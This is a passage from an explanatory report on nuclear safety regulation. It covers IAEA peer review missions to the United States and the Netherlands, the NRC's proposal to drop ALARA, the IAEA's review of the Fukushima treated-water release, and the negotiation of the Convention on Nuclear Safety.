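In October 2010 an IRRS mission, a team of foreign regulators and IAEA staff, compared the American system for regulating operating nuclear power plants with the IAEA standards. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Report to the United States of America* (2011) describes the system as comprehensive and mature, but advises the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to consider bringing more of the IAEA's principles and practices into its regulations. The team made two recommendations and twenty suggestions. A smaller team returned in February 2014 and closed all but one recommendation and one suggestion.

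One suggestion concerned who is responsible for safety. Under GSR Part 1, the IAEA standard on governments and regulators, the government must expressly assign prime responsibility to the organisation that runs the plant. The reviewers found no direct statement of this in American law, so they suggested that the NRC give licensees a clear and consistent message. The NRC did so in a 2011 policy statement, writing that those who carry out regulated activities "bear the primary responsibility" for safety.

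The 2014 team accepted this, although it noted that the statement was not legally binding. The IAEA requirement, read literally, calls for more than a regulator's policy, but the team reasoned that American licences, inspections and penalties already made operators responsible in practice. However, it was "not convinced" that all operators were doing enough to upgrade their plants voluntarily. This matters more than the lack of a legally binding statement, because operators with prime responsibility are supposed to look for improvements without waiting for an order.

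Another suggestion was that the NRC evaluate what harmonising its rules with the IAEA standards would add to safety. The 2014 team closed it because the NRC had started comparing drafts systematically and had committed to reviewing each Regulatory Guide every five years, taking new IAEA standards into account. In 2022 the NRC lengthened that interval to ten years, though it can still review a guide earlier if an international standard changes.

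The NRC has sometimes used the results of an IAEA practice without adopting the practice itself. Many countries require a periodic safety review, usually every ten years, in which the operator compares the whole plant with modern standards. The United States has no such requirement and relies on continuous oversight and separate reviews when a licence is renewed. After the 2010 mission, the NRC had Argonne National Laboratory study several foreign reviews. The study and further staff work identified 371 issues, which the NRC sorted by whether its existing rules and procedures already covered them. The 2014 team approved of this work but still thought that a comprehensive review by the operator would add value.

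The suggestion that stayed open concerned accidents that a plant's safety systems must be able to handle. For these accidents, American rules allow a calculated dose of up to 250 millisieverts (mSv) over two hours to a person at the site boundary. The reviewers cited countries, including Bulgaria, Finland, Slovakia and the United Kingdom, where the criterion was between 1 and 10 mSv over a year. The IAEA's design standard requires that such accidents have at most a minor effect outside the plant and that nobody nearby needs protective measures. Official US guidance recommends sheltering at a projected dose of 10 mSv, so a design could meet the NRC's criterion even if people nearby would have to stay indoors.

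The NRC asked nine foreign regulators how they used ALARA in setting these criteria, but received too little information to show that a stricter criterion would bring a substantial benefit. Without that evidence, the backfit rule prevented its staff from imposing one. The NRC also noted that the 250 mSv figure was for accidents of exceedingly low probability. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference in safety, because the American calculation assumes that a large part of the reactor core melts, which many other countries treat as a separate, more severe category of accident. Even so, the case shows that a domestic rule on costs can decide whether a regulator adopts an international standard, even while the technical argument remains unsettled.

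### British principles and European reference levels

Britain can adopt IAEA standards more easily because its law is less specific. It requires operators to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable" and leaves most engineering decisions to them. Inspectors judge the result against the *Safety Assessment Principles*, which the regulator wrote as guidance for its staff. For the 2006 edition, it compared the principles with the IAEA standards to find missing subjects. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), today's regulator, revised them again in 2014 after the Fukushima accident.

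ONR can add an IAEA idea to these principles without asking Parliament for a new law. An inspector can then treat the addition as good practice and ask why a plant falls short. The operator has to show that it has achieved the same protection in another way, or that the cost of compliance would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The disadvantage is that a company reading the principles before submitting a design can't tell exactly how much an inspector will consider reasonable.

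The 17 national regulators then in the Western European Nuclear Regulators Association (WENRA) used IAEA standards as the main source for common "reference levels", which are specific requirements that each country agreed to meet. The levels eventually numbered several hundred and covered reactors, waste storage and decommissioning. The newer European levels that the Dutch regulator added to the Borssele licence in 2018 came from this work.

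In WENRA's 2006 reactor study, each regulator rated its country twice against every level, once for its formal rules and once for its plants. An A meant the country met the level, a B that it differed but could justify the difference on safety grounds, and a C that it needed to change something. Regulators from other countries questioned these ratings, and each country then drew up a plan to deal with its Cs. The study generally found more gaps in the rules than in the plants, so operators were often already doing what their country's law did not yet require.

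The B rating made selective adoption easier to defend. A country could keep its own approach if it explained the choice to other regulators who knew the subject. The NRC also records differences in its Regulatory Guides, but it doesn't need a group of foreign regulators to accept its explanation. WENRA had advantages that would be hard to reproduce elsewhere, because its members were neighbours with a shared interest in one another's plants, and most belonged to the European Union or were about to join.

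### The American proposal to drop ALARA

American radiation rules have long required licensees to stay within dose limits and to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA). In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, directing the NRC to reconsider ALARA and the linear no-threshold model behind it, and to consider "determinate" limits, meaning fixed doses below which operators would not have to take further precautions.

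The linear no-threshold model assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, however small the dose. Research on atomic bomb survivors and other exposed groups supports this down to about 100 mSv. Below that level, cancers from other causes make any effect very hard to detect. The usual estimate is that a dose of 1,000 mSv raises the risk of fatal cancer by about 5 percentage points. At that rate, if 10,000 people each received 10 mSv, about five more would die of cancer, in addition to the roughly 2,000 who would die of it anyway.

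The NRC decided to keep the model because it found no alternative with enough scientific support. It also rejected determinate limits for cancer risk, citing a 2020 analysis which suggested that any safe threshold would be no higher than 10 mSv. American workers may receive 50 mSv a year. The proposal would nevertheless remove ALARA from the regulations and replace it with a "graded approach", under which licensees must take more precautions as doses pass thresholds below the limits.

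| | IAEA standard, GSR Part 3 | Current NRC rules | NRC proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual limit for workers | 20 mSv averaged over five years, at most 50 in one year | 50 mSv | 50 mSv |
| Annual limit for the lens of the eye | 20 mSv averaged over five years, at most 50 in one year | 150 mSv | 150 mSv |
| Annual limit for the public | 1 mSv | 1 mSv | 1 mSv |
| Duty below the limits | Optimise protection (ALARA) | ALARA | Graded precautions |

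The NRC's proposal keeps the limits the same but makes them easier to exceed. Workers could exceed certain annual limits if their doses over several years stayed within a longer-term limit. Licensees could apply for higher public limits case by case, and people caring for patients receiving radioactive treatment could volunteer for higher doses. The NRC also proposed raising the dose limits for radioactive releases, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026).

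#### The NRC's reasons

The NRC mainly objects that ALARA has no clear stopping point. It believes licensees and inspectors have come to expect any available dose reduction, whether or not it is reasonable. Companies differ widely in how much they will spend to avoid a given dose, and their figures are generally well above the NRC's benchmark. The agency also sees a risk of inconsistent enforcement. When the NRC (2026) announced the proposal, its chairman, Ho Nieh, said, "Our radiation dose limits remain unchanged", and presented the proposal as removing ambiguity.

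Under the proposal, a licensee could use a cost test to show that a further precaution was unreasonable. The American Institute of Physics reported an example threshold of $5,200 per person-rem. A person-rem is a total dose of 10 mSv, however many people share it. If new shielding would reduce the doses of ten workers by 1 mSv each, the total reduction would be one person-rem, and the licensee could decline to install the shielding if it cost more than $5,200. A licensee can apply a dollar threshold in advance much more easily than the word "reasonably" alone.

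Five years earlier, in 2021, the NRC had defended ALARA when it rejected three petitions to abandon the linear model and raise dose limits. It explained then that licensees complied with ALARA by taking reasonable measures and did not have to reach the lowest possible dose. It still considers that description correct, but now believes that practice has moved too far from that description for a clarification to have a lasting effect.

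There is some evidence of the misunderstanding that the NRC complains of. The summary of Brumfiel (2026), *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*, describes a principle designed to keep exposure "as low as possible", which leaves out "reasonably". But a common misunderstanding doesn't show how much the rule costs. The NRC's draft analysis estimates that the whole proposal would save industry about $9.5 million a year, or roughly $100,000 per power reactor if all the savings went to power reactors. The estimate omits benefits that the NRC could not quantify, but it gives little support to the idea that ALARA has been a major obstacle to nuclear power.

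#### The case against the change

The strongest objection follows from the NRC's own position that risk rises with dose and that it can't identify a safe dose. On that view, a worker who receives 40 mSv is at greater risk than one who receives 10, although both are within the limit, so a duty to reduce the higher dose when this is cheap and easy makes sense. The NRC answers that the graded approach keeps the reasonable part of that duty. How much of the duty remains will depend on the approach's thresholds and on how strictly inspectors apply the cost test.

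ALARA has also made the high American dose limit for workers, 50 mSv a year, matter less. In 1990 the International Commission on Radiological Protection recommended the 20 mSv limit that the IAEA now uses. The NRC declined to adopt it in 1991, and in 2012 its commissioners rejected a staff recommendation to prepare a reduction. Few workers at American power plants come near even 20 mSv, partly because operators have worked for decades to keep doses down. If those efforts weakened, the difference between the two limits would matter much more.

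The NRC expects existing licensees could keep their programmes unchanged, so doses at current plants might rise little, if at all. The greater effect may be on new plants, whose designers must decide early how much shielding to install and how far workers should be from radioactive equipment. These features are expensive to change after construction.

Several participants at a public meeting also objected that the 45-day comment period was too short for such a large change, according to the American Society for Nondestructive Testing (ASNT, 2026), whose members use radiation to inspect materials. The NRC reportedly refused to extend it. David Garmon, an NRC staff member, clarified that a proposed figure of 0.25 mSv for radioactive releases was a threshold for reporting. Plants would still have to monitor smaller releases.

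#### Whether the proposal meets GSR Part 3

Requirement 11 of GSR Part 3 obliges regulators to set and enforce requirements for optimisation, and licensees to optimise protection. Optimisation is the standard's term for applying ALARA, and it covers the size of doses, the number of people exposed and the likelihood of exposure. The NRC maintains that its graded approach satisfies this requirement. In its view, the regulator can decide in general terms what is reasonable, and a licensee that follows the regulations has optimised protection.

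The standard leaves the regulator considerable discretion and doesn't require the acronym ALARA to appear in national law, but the NRC's argument is weaker on the purpose of the new rule. The rule defines the graded approach as a way to provide reasonable assurance that doses do not exceed the limit. Optimisation assumes that everyone is already within the limit and means checking whether they could be better protected at a reasonable cost. The proposed cost test comes closer to this than the dose thresholds do, so the NRC would have a better case if licensees had to use the test to find worthwhile improvements and could not use it only to reject them.

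The Convention on Nuclear Safety binds the United States on this point, although GSR Part 3 does not. Article 15 of the Convention requires each party to take appropriate steps to keep radiation exposures from normal plant operation as low as reasonably achievable and, separately, to ensure that nobody's dose exceeds national limits. The NRC argues that meeting Requirement 11 of GSR Part 3 also satisfies Article 15. A country that is free to depart from an IAEA standard may still have to defend its approach under a treaty that contains the same principle.

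The same proposal would move one American criterion closer to the IAEA's. It would introduce a criterion of 100 mSv for the accident analyses that the 2014 reviewers had criticised, although that is still ten times the highest foreign example they gave. It would also remove the stricter criteria, set as fractions of 250 mSv, that the NRC now applies to some less severe accidents, so not every analysis would become stricter.

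#### Status of the rule

The rule was still a proposal in September 2026. The NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026), a schedule from February, lists 23 November 2026 as the last date for this rule, apparently for final publication. By July the planned date was 31 December, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a group that supports advanced reactors. Comments closed on 31 August, and the next day the group's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gave 17 February 2027. The Energy Department, which runs its own nuclear sites, had already stopped using ALARA by July, Fortune (2026) reported.

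### Good and bad reasons for being selective

Some differences from IAEA standards come from a country's legal system and may have little effect on safety. In the United States, writing the operator's prime responsibility into an act of Congress would add little if licences already enforce it. If Britain turned its principles into binding rules, inspectors might have less freedom to ask for improvements. In such cases a regulator can reasonably keep its own wording, as long as it can show where the IAEA's requirement appears in its system.

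Sunk investment is a harder reason to judge, because a new requirement that is sensible for a planned reactor may be wasteful for one with ten years left to run. Past investment can also discourage changes that a regulator's own staff support, as happened when the NRC tried to update its radiation rules. In 2014 it asked for views on aligning the rules with newer international recommendations, and received 90 individual comments and about 3,000 form letters. Most commenters opposed the revision, largely because they doubted that the safety benefit would justify the cost. The NRC abandoned the work in December 2016 because it concluded that the existing rules gave adequate protection. It may have been right, but if a regulator applies the same reasoning to every revision, its rules can fall decades behind without any single decision looking unreasonable. The main structure of the American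 rules still dates from 1991 and draws on recommendations from 1977.

Technical disagreement is the best reason to depart from a standard, but it is also the easiest to claim. The NRC's caution about the lens of the eye is at least partly technical, because scientists are still unsure at what dose cataracts begin. Its refusal to lower the annual limit for workers is based more on a judgement about costs. The reasons for the ALARA proposal are mixed, because the NRC accepts the scientific model but disputes how people have applied it. When a regulator states which kind of reason it has, others can more easily decide whether to follow.

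Companies that sell reactors abroad bear much of the cost of these differences. When EDF, the French utility building two reactors at Hinkley Point in England, announced a further delay in January 2024, it said British regulations had required 7,000 substantial design changes. As a result, the plant needed 35 percent more steel and 25 percent more concrete. EDF had an interest in blaming the rules for its delays, and some of the changes may have improved safety. But France and Britain both belonged to WENRA and used the IAEA standards, so shared requirements don't guarantee that two regulators will accept the same design.

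Dropping ALARA could create a similar problem for American vendors. A company might save money by using less shielding in a reactor for the domestic market, then have to add the shielding back for Poland, where EU law requires optimisation. Designing for the stricter market from the start would avoid this but lose the saving that the NRC wants to make possible. American companies' current designs should cause less trouble, because their designers worked under the existing rule.

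The IAEA began the Nuclear Harmonization and Standardization Initiative in 2022 to reduce these costs, mainly for small modular reactors, whose makers hope to build many identical units. In one part, companies try to agree on common technical needs. In the other, regulators work out how to share information, review a design jointly before anyone applies for a licence, and use one another's assessments. Each country keeps its own law and makes its own final decision, so the initiative can't remove a difference like the one over ALARA, but it can help a vendor learn of the difference before finishing the design.

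Regulators can also cooperate in smaller groups. The NRC and its Canadian counterpart agreed in 2019 to work together on reviews of new reactors, and ONR joined them in 2024. The designs they have examined together include GE Vernova's BWRX-300. Three regulators with very different rules can share much of the analysis, such as checking whether a computer model predicts cooling correctly, even if each applies its own criterion to the result. This may save a vendor more money than further negotiation over common wording would, because much of the expense comes from proving the same facts several times.

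## Inviting an outside review against the standards

A regulator that compares its own rules with the IAEA standards can overlook a long-standing gap. Governments can therefore ask foreign regulators to make the comparison, usually through an Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) mission. The Netherlands hosted missions in 2014 and 2023, with a follow-up in 2018. The reports are public, so readers can trace individual findings over those nine years.

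### From invitation to follow-up

A mission starts with a request from the government. The Dutch government made its request in August 2012, more than two years before the reviewers arrived. In May 2014 the team's leaders met Dutch officials to agree on the scope. They excluded from the review most aspects of radiation protection for workers, and the overlap between safety and security, according to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Report to the Netherlands* (2014).

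The host then assesses itself against the standards and drafts a plan for fixing the weaknesses it finds. Much of a mission's value may come from this step, because officials have to find the national rule that meets each requirement before the reviewers ask about it. The team that visited the Netherlands in 2023 acknowledged that many of its findings confirmed what the Dutch had already found.

The 2014 visit lasted eleven days. Twenty regulators from 17 countries and five IAEA staff members interviewed officials and watched Dutch inspectors work at six sites, including the Borssele power plant, an enrichment plant and a hospital. The team leader, Andrej Stritar of Slovenia, presented the results at a closing meeting, where the minister of economic affairs accepted the report.

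Each finding consists of an observation, a quotation from a numbered passage in the standards, and the team's advice or praise. There are three kinds:

| Finding | Wording | Dutch example, 2014 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | "should" | Separate the regulator from the ministry responsible for energy policy | GSR Part 1, paragraph 2.8 |
| Suggestion | "should consider" | Involve managers in all significant enforcement actions, except urgent ones | A Safety Guide, GS-G-1.3, paragraph 5.6 |
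| Good practice | Praise | Rules for detecting and safely managing radioactive scrap metal | GSR Part 1, Requirement 9 |

A team makes a recommendation when a country does not fully meet a requirement. A suggestion is milder and invites the regulator to consider another approach. According to the IAEA's explanation of the service, a suggestion can be based on a requirement, a guide or a commitment such as a code of conduct. A good practice is something outstanding that other countries could copy. Even recommendations use "should" rather than the "shall" of the requirements behind them, because a mission cannot give a government orders.

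A smaller team returns a few years later to check progress. Stritar led the Dutch follow-up in November 2018 too, with eight other regulators. The government had also asked the team to look at special arrangements for transporting radioactive material, because members of parliament had raised concerns about them. The reviewers found that Dutch approvals lacked two administrative details that SSR-6 requires. The omissions did not affect safety, and the Dutch regulator, ANVS, corrected its licence format during the visit, according to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-up Report to the Netherlands* (2018).

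### Reviews of operating plants

The Agency's other well-known service, the Operational Safety Review Team (OSART), examines how staff run a plant. It might watch how operators hand over at the end of a shift, whereas an IRRS team might ask whether the regulator has enough inspectors. An OSART team has up to 16 experts, none from the host country, and its leader visits the plant to prepare 12 to 18 months before the mission, according to the IAEA's guide for hosts. According to the IAEA's *What happens after an OSART mission?*, three to five members return about 18 months after the mission to interview staff, read documents and walk through the plant.

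According to an IAEA analysis reported in World Nuclear News' *IAEA highlights effectiveness of peer safety reviews*, plants had resolved or were making satisfactory progress on over 95 percent of the issues by the time of the follow-up. The figure is encouraging, but it combines finished and unfinished work and comes from the IAEA, which runs the reviews. It also covers plant operators, who can change a procedure faster than a government can change a law.

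### What happened to the Dutch findings

| Mission | Recommendations | Suggestions | Good practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | 26 | 19 | 2 |
| Still open after the 2018 follow-up | 1 | 0 | – |
| June 2023 | 26 | 14 | 2 |

The 2018 team closed 44 of the 45 recommendations and suggestions. Some of the changes were clear improvements. The Dutch, for example, put the operator's prime responsibility for safety into a binding regulation, whereas the American NRC had answered a similar suggestion with a policy statement.

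But the team closed several findings before the work on them was finished, because of "progress made and confidence in the effective completion". One concerned money for decommissioning, the dismantling of a shut-down facility. The Dutch were still preparing the law that would require the enrichment plant to guarantee these funds. Another concerned learning from experience in other countries. ANVS had set up a database for this, but it was still empty.

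The IAEA's *Report of the Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to the Netherlands* (2023) returns to some of the same subjects. In 2014 the reviewers had recommended a single, overarching national policy and strategy for safety. The government responded with a reader's guide to its existing documents, which the 2018 team accepted while noting that there was still no consolidated policy document. In 2023 a largely new team cited the same paragraph of GSR Part 1 and recommended that the government develop a national strategy, so the 2018 team had probably been generous in accepting the guide.

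The one recommendation left open in 2018 was to set rules for releasing a former nuclear site from regulatory control. ANVS expected to have these rules by about 2025, when the next reactor was due to close. The 2023 team made a similar recommendation, this time to the government. It also suggested standardising licence conditions for nuclear facilities, and ANVS did this for Borssele in April 2026.

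The Dutch may have made progress even though both totals were 26. The 2023 mission also covered the protection of workers, and the IAEA had revised several standards in the meantime. The reports contain a warning against treating the number of findings as a measure of a country's system or comparing it with other countries' numbers.

### How the Netherlands got a single regulator

The best-known change is the creation of ANVS. In 2014, several bodies in different ministries shared responsibility for regulating nuclear safety, and the minister mainly responsible for it was also in charge of energy policy. The reviewers recommended separating the two roles to meet GSR Part 1's independence requirement. NucNet, a nuclear news agency, reported in 2018 that the government had consolidated the regulatory functions following the mission's recommendations.

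The order of events makes this doubtful:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| By April 2013 | The lower house of parliament calls for a single, independent authority |
| November 2013 | The IAEA gives the government advice on how to set it up |
| January 2014 | The cabinet decides to create ANVS |
| November 2014 | The IRRS mission recommends separating the regulator from the energy ministry |
| January 2015 | The existing offices merge into one organisation under the infrastructure ministry |
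| May 2015 | Responsibility for nuclear safety policy moves to the infrastructure minister |
| 2016 | Parliament amends the Nuclear Energy Act |
| August 2017 | ANVS becomes legally independent |

The cabinet had therefore made its decision ten months before the mission, and the reviewers knew this. The infrastructure minister later gave parliament other reasons in the Tweede Kamer's *Nota naar aanleiding van het verslag* (2016): several new nuclear projects needed complicated licences, countries had interpreted regulatory independence more strictly since Fukushima, and the EU had amended its nuclear safety directive accordingly.

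The standards mattered mostly before the mission. The government was trying to avoid creating new independent agencies, but in its explanation of the bill, the Tweede Kamer's *Memorie van toelichting* (2015), it justified an exception because independence was an international obligation as well as a national wish. It cited the Convention on Nuclear Safety and EU law, then used the IAEA standards to explain what independence meant in practice, such as enough money and freedom to speak to the public. The mission added outside support for a reform already under way, which may have made the reform harder to abandon.

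The mission's influence on staffing is easier to see. Dutch regulators told the 2014 team that they had too few people to do all their work in depth. They had only one expert in reactor physics, for example. The team recommended that the regulator assess its needs and make sure it had enough resources. The minister promised parliament that she would work on this in 2016, and after a consultant's study ANVS hired more staff. The mission let the regulators point to a foreign team that agreed with them.

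Outside reviewers can also be easier to satisfy than a country's own evaluators. The 2018 team concluded that ANVS could advise on policy and still regulate independently. However, *Beantwoording van de 7 vragen uit het Integraal afwegingskader* (Internetconsultatie.nl) reports that a Dutch evaluation in 2019 recommended moving responsibility for policy back to a ministry. Parliament later changed ANVS's role in an act of April 2024 (Staatsblad, *Wet van 10 april 2024, houdende wijziging van de Kernenergiewet*, 2024).

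### The treated water at Fukushima

A state can also ask the IAEA to review a single project. In April 2021 Japan decided to release more than a million tonnes of treated water from the Fukushima Daiichi site into the Pacific and asked the IAEA to check the plan against the safety standards. Treatment removes most radioactive substances but not tritium, a form of hydrogen that becomes part of the water itself. The plant's owner, TEPCO, therefore planned to dilute the water with seawater and release it over several decades.

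The IAEA set up a task force of its own staff and eleven outside experts, including one each from China, South Korea and Russia. The task force reviewed TEPCO's safety case and the Japanese regulator's work against GSR Part 3 and the Safety Guides on discharges and environmental assessment. IAEA laboratories and others in France, South Korea, Switzerland and the United States analysed samples to check TEPCO's measurements.

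In July 2023 the Agency concluded that the plan was consistent with the relevant standards and that its radiological effect on people and the environment would be negligible. TEPCO had estimated that the most exposed people would receive no more than about 0.00003 millisieverts a year, roughly 1/30,000 of the public limit. Director General Rafael Grossi wrote in his foreword that the report was "neither a recommendation nor an endorsement of that policy".

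China objected that the Agency had relied on Japanese data and samples, that nobody had shown the treatment equipment would work reliably for decades, and that the report did not fully reflect the views of all the experts. When the release began in August 2023, China banned all Japanese seafood. Scientists advising the Pacific Islands Forum, a regional group of governments, also thought that TEPCO had sampled too few tanks and that Japan should have considered other options more seriously, such as using the water to make concrete.

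The IAEA answered the doubts about data with more measurements. The laboratories' results agreed with TEPCO's. The IAEA also opened an office at the site and kept testing the water after the release began. In September 2024 it agreed with Japan to let other countries take part in the sampling, and Chinese scientists have since collected their own samples. These checks can't prove that the equipment will work in twenty years, but with them in place someone would probably notice if it failed. Grossi acknowledged that one or two of the experts might have had concerns but said that none had raised them with him.

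The objection about alternatives is harder to answer. GSR Part 3 requires a practice to be justified, meaning it should do more good than harm overall. Arjun Makhijani, one of the Forum's advisers, argued that the Agency could not call the plan consistent with the standards without examining whether it was justified. The Agency replied that justification was a decision for the Japanese government, which had asked for the review only after choosing to release the water. That is a fair description of the division of responsibilities, and it doesn't weaken the finding that the doses would be tiny. But it means Japan's neighbours could not learn from the review whether releasing the water was the best option.

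China agreed in June 2025 to resume seafood imports from most of Japan, then reportedly stopped them again that November during a dispute over Taiwan. Its trade policy seems to have depended on much more than the radiation measurements.

### Who gets reviewed, and with what effect

The Agency has carried out well over a hundred IRRS missions, including follow-ups, since 2006. It invited one to review its own radiation safety rules in autumn 2024, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA is subject of an IRRS review mission for first time* (2024). That review partly makes up for the lack of an outside regulator over its laboratories.

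Several large nuclear countries have hosted few review missions. The United States had one in 2010 and a follow-up. Russia had one in 2009 and a follow-up in 2013, and India did not host its first until 2015, 46 years after its first power reactors started up. North Korea, which left the Agency in 1994, has hosted none. EU members have less choice, because a directive requires them to invite an international review of their nuclear safety framework and regulator at least every ten years, though they keep some control over the scope and timing.

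A team that stays for two weeks can compare laws with the standards, notice a missing procedure and ask inspectors how they work. It can't certify that a country's reactors are safe. Japan hosted a mission in 2007, less than four years before the Fukushima accident. The team also depends heavily on what the host provides. In 2023 the Netherlands supplied full information on the management system of only one authority, ANVS, so the team couldn't review the others.

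The first public account of a mission is usually brief and polite. Twelve foreign experts reviewed nuclear regulation in Jordan, which has a research reactor and is considering small power reactors, and praised its "well-established regulatory framework". World Nuclear News' *IAEA reviews Jordan's nuclear regulatory framework* (2026) listed seven areas of good performance and four for improvement, including more consistent regulation and better record-keeping. Outsiders can't yet judge how serious these weaknesses are, because the Jordanian government won't receive the full report until about February 2027.

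A state that ignores a finding faces no penalty. It may be embarrassed at the follow-up mission, but that mission also requires the state's invitation. A finding's effect therefore depends largely on who reads the report at home. The Dutch minister had to answer parliament's questions about staffing when the mission's criticism was already public. If a government keeps the report confidential, or nobody in parliament asks about it, the same criticism may have no effect.

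## Reporting and being reviewed under the Convention on Nuclear Safety

IRRS missions take place only at a government's invitation, but every party to the Convention on Nuclear Safety must report on the safety measures for its nuclear power plants and answer other parties' questions, normally every three years. The Convention has no inspectors or penalties. Its negotiators called it an "incentive" convention, expecting governments to improve safety because other governments were watching and could help.

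### From Chernobyl to a treaty

In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and radioactive material spread across much of Europe. Within five months, states adopted one treaty on notifying other countries of an accident and another on assistance (Flakus and Johnson, *Binding Agreements for Nuclear Safety*, 1998). Both cover the response to an accident, and neither obliges a country to run its reactors safely.

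After communist rule ended in eastern Europe, Western governments worried about the region's older Soviet-designed reactors. Many lacked emergency core cooling, a structure to contain radioactive releases, or properly trained staff, according to *Progress Toward International Agreement to Improve Reactor Safety* (1993), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO. Many of the countries running them also had no independent or effective regulator.

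The German environment minister, Klaus Töpfer, proposed a safety convention at an IAEA conference in September 1991. A group of legal and technical experts met seven times between May 1992 and February 1994 to draft it. By their second meeting they had agreed that it should have an "incentive character", according to *International convention on nuclear safety*, an account by IAEA staff members Jankowitsch and Flakus. Representatives of 84 countries adopted the text without a vote on 17 June 1994, and it entered into force in October 1996.

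### Why the negotiators chose principles and peer review

When GAO interviewed officials from 24 countries during the negotiations on the Convention, 21 preferred general principles and opposed international enforcement. The other three wanted binding technical standards and an international regulator to enforce them, and two of those three favoured compulsory inspections.

The three countries that favoured binding standards had no nuclear power plants, but all had neighbours that did. GAO did not name the three, but only four countries on its list had no plant running or under construction: Austria, Ireland, Italy and Portugal. All 18 countries with operating plants, including the United States, Russia, France, Britain, Germany, Japan and China, therefore opposed binding standards. The split followed each country's interests, since the standards would have restricted the countries with reactors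 and protected their neighbours.

The opponents mainly objected that an international regulator would infringe their sovereignty. They also thought that detailed standards would take too long to negotiate and would not suit the many types of reactor. The United States added that states might agree only on a "lowest common denominator", weaker than many national rules. Two of the three dissenting countries replied that Western plants already exceeded the international standards, and that the standards were needed to bring the worst reactors up to a minimum. Their argument was stronger, because a minimum does not stop states from doing more.

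A better argument for general principles was that more countries would sign. US officials believed that countries with dangerous reactors would stay out of a treaty they could not comply with. Stoiber (1994) wrote in *Status of the International Nuclear Safety Convention (INSC)*, a memo to the NRC's commissioners, that some governments feared being "automatically in violation of the convention at the moment we sign". A strict treaty might therefore have bound only the countries that needed it least. The drawback of general principles was that countries with dangerous reactors might join without changing much. The deputy head of the IAEA's nuclear safety division told GAO that the convention would be technically flawed unless it addressed the deficient reactors.

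Stoiber also wrote that no state had been willing to accept a multilateral regulator. This is hard to reconcile with GAO's interviews, unless the three dissenters had dropped their position by then.

States disagreed about much else, and the final text shows who prevailed:

| Who | What they wanted | What the treaty contains |
|---|---|---|
| United States and six others in GAO's survey | Power plants only | Power plants only |
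| 16 of the 24 countries | Other facilities too, especially for waste | A call in the preamble for a separate waste treaty |
| India | Military installations included | Civil plants only |
| Brazil, China, Cuba, India and Pakistan | A provision on technical cooperation | A phrase in Article 1, with no separate duty |
| Senior IAEA safety officials | A role in analysing reports and verifying progress | The IAEA as secretariat |
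| United States | Entry into force after about 20 states with operating plants had ratified | 22 ratifications, including 17 states that had started up a reactor |

Developing countries had hoped for stronger provisions on cooperation. Pakistan's representative on the IAEA Board wanted suppliers to provide "unhindered access to nuclear safety technology" throughout a plant's life. The final text mentions safety-related technical cooperation "where appropriate", which gives poor countries little basis for demanding help.

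The United States expected to change nothing at home. Heltemes (1994) concluded in *Open Ended Working Group (OEWG) Meeting Seven on an International Nuclear Convention*, another NRC memo, that US reactors and regulations already complied with the draft. The United States saw the treaty largely as a way to influence other countries, above all those with Soviet-designed reactors.

### What the parties have to do

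The Convention applies to land-based civil nuclear power plants and to the storage and treatment of radioactive material on the same sites. It does not cover research reactors, separate reprocessing plants, military reactors or floating power stations. It stops applying to a plant once the operator has permanently removed the fuel from the core and stored it safely, and the regulator has agreed to a decommissioning programme.

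The IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) sets out these main duties:

| Subject | What each party must provide for | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Existing plants | A prompt safety review and all reasonably practicable improvements | 6 |
| Law | National safety rules, licensing, inspection and enforcement | 7 |
| Regulatory body | Adequate powers, skills, staff and money, and separation from bodies that promote or use nuclear energy | 8 |
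| Licence holder | Prime responsibility for safety | 9 |
| Emergencies | Tested plans, and information for nearby states | 16 |
| Siting | Assessment of hazards to and from the plant, and consultation with neighbours it is likely to affect | 17 |
| Design | Several layers of protection, and technology proven by experience or testing | 18 |
| Operation | Operating limits, approved procedures, incident reports and learning from experience | 19 |

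Under Article 5, each party must report before every review meeting on what it has done to implement each of its obligations under the Convention. These include obligations on funding, staff training, quality assurance, safety assessments and radiation doses. Article 20 requires the parties to hold these meetings and gives each of them a reasonable opportunity to discuss the others' reports.

The Convention's duties vary in strength. A party "shall establish" a regulatory body, so compliance is a yes-or-no question. For design and operation, it must take "the appropriate steps to ensure" that requirements are met, and a government with a badly designed plant could argue that its steps were appropriate.

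Article 6, which matters most for old reactors, is even weaker on shutting plants down. If a plant cannot be brought up to an acceptable level of safety, plans to shut it down "should be implemented" as soon as practically possible, and states may consider energy supply and economic impact when deciding the timing. The article sets no deadline, although some officials had told GAO that the treaty would not improve safety without one.

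Under the convention, a party planning a new plant must consult nearby parties that the plant is likely to affect and, if they ask, give them enough information to make their own assessment, but they cannot veto the plant. Countries without plants must also prepare and test emergency plans if an accident in a neighbouring country could affect them.

### How the Convention treats the IAEA standards

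The Convention's main obligations come largely from a set of safety principles that the IAEA published in 1993, one of the three sets that SF-1 later replaced. These principles, from the top tier of the IAEA's standards, thus became treaty law, while the detailed requirements and guides remained advice.

The preamble makes this division explicit by committing the parties to fundamental principles rather than "detailed safety standards". The parties also recognise that international guidelines, "updated from time to time", can provide guidance on achieving a high level of safety. This wording settled a dispute among the delegations. Several of them, including some that opposed making international standards binding, had wanted to use the standards to measure countries' progress. The United States resisted giving the standards special recognition because it thought a good review depended mainly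 on experience and expertise.

The standards still enter the reviews through the people involved. The parties' rules, the IAEA's *Guidelines regarding the Review Process under the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2023), recommend that the official who drafts the findings on each country know "internationally endorsed safety standards". Governments also cite the standards in their defence. Swiss law, for example, requires safety measures to reflect the state of the art, which Switzerland defines using the IAEA standards. Ignoring the standards would not in itself breach the Convention, but a party that did so would have to explain to foreign regulators, most of whom know the standards well, how it met the same principles.

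### Confidentiality and disputes

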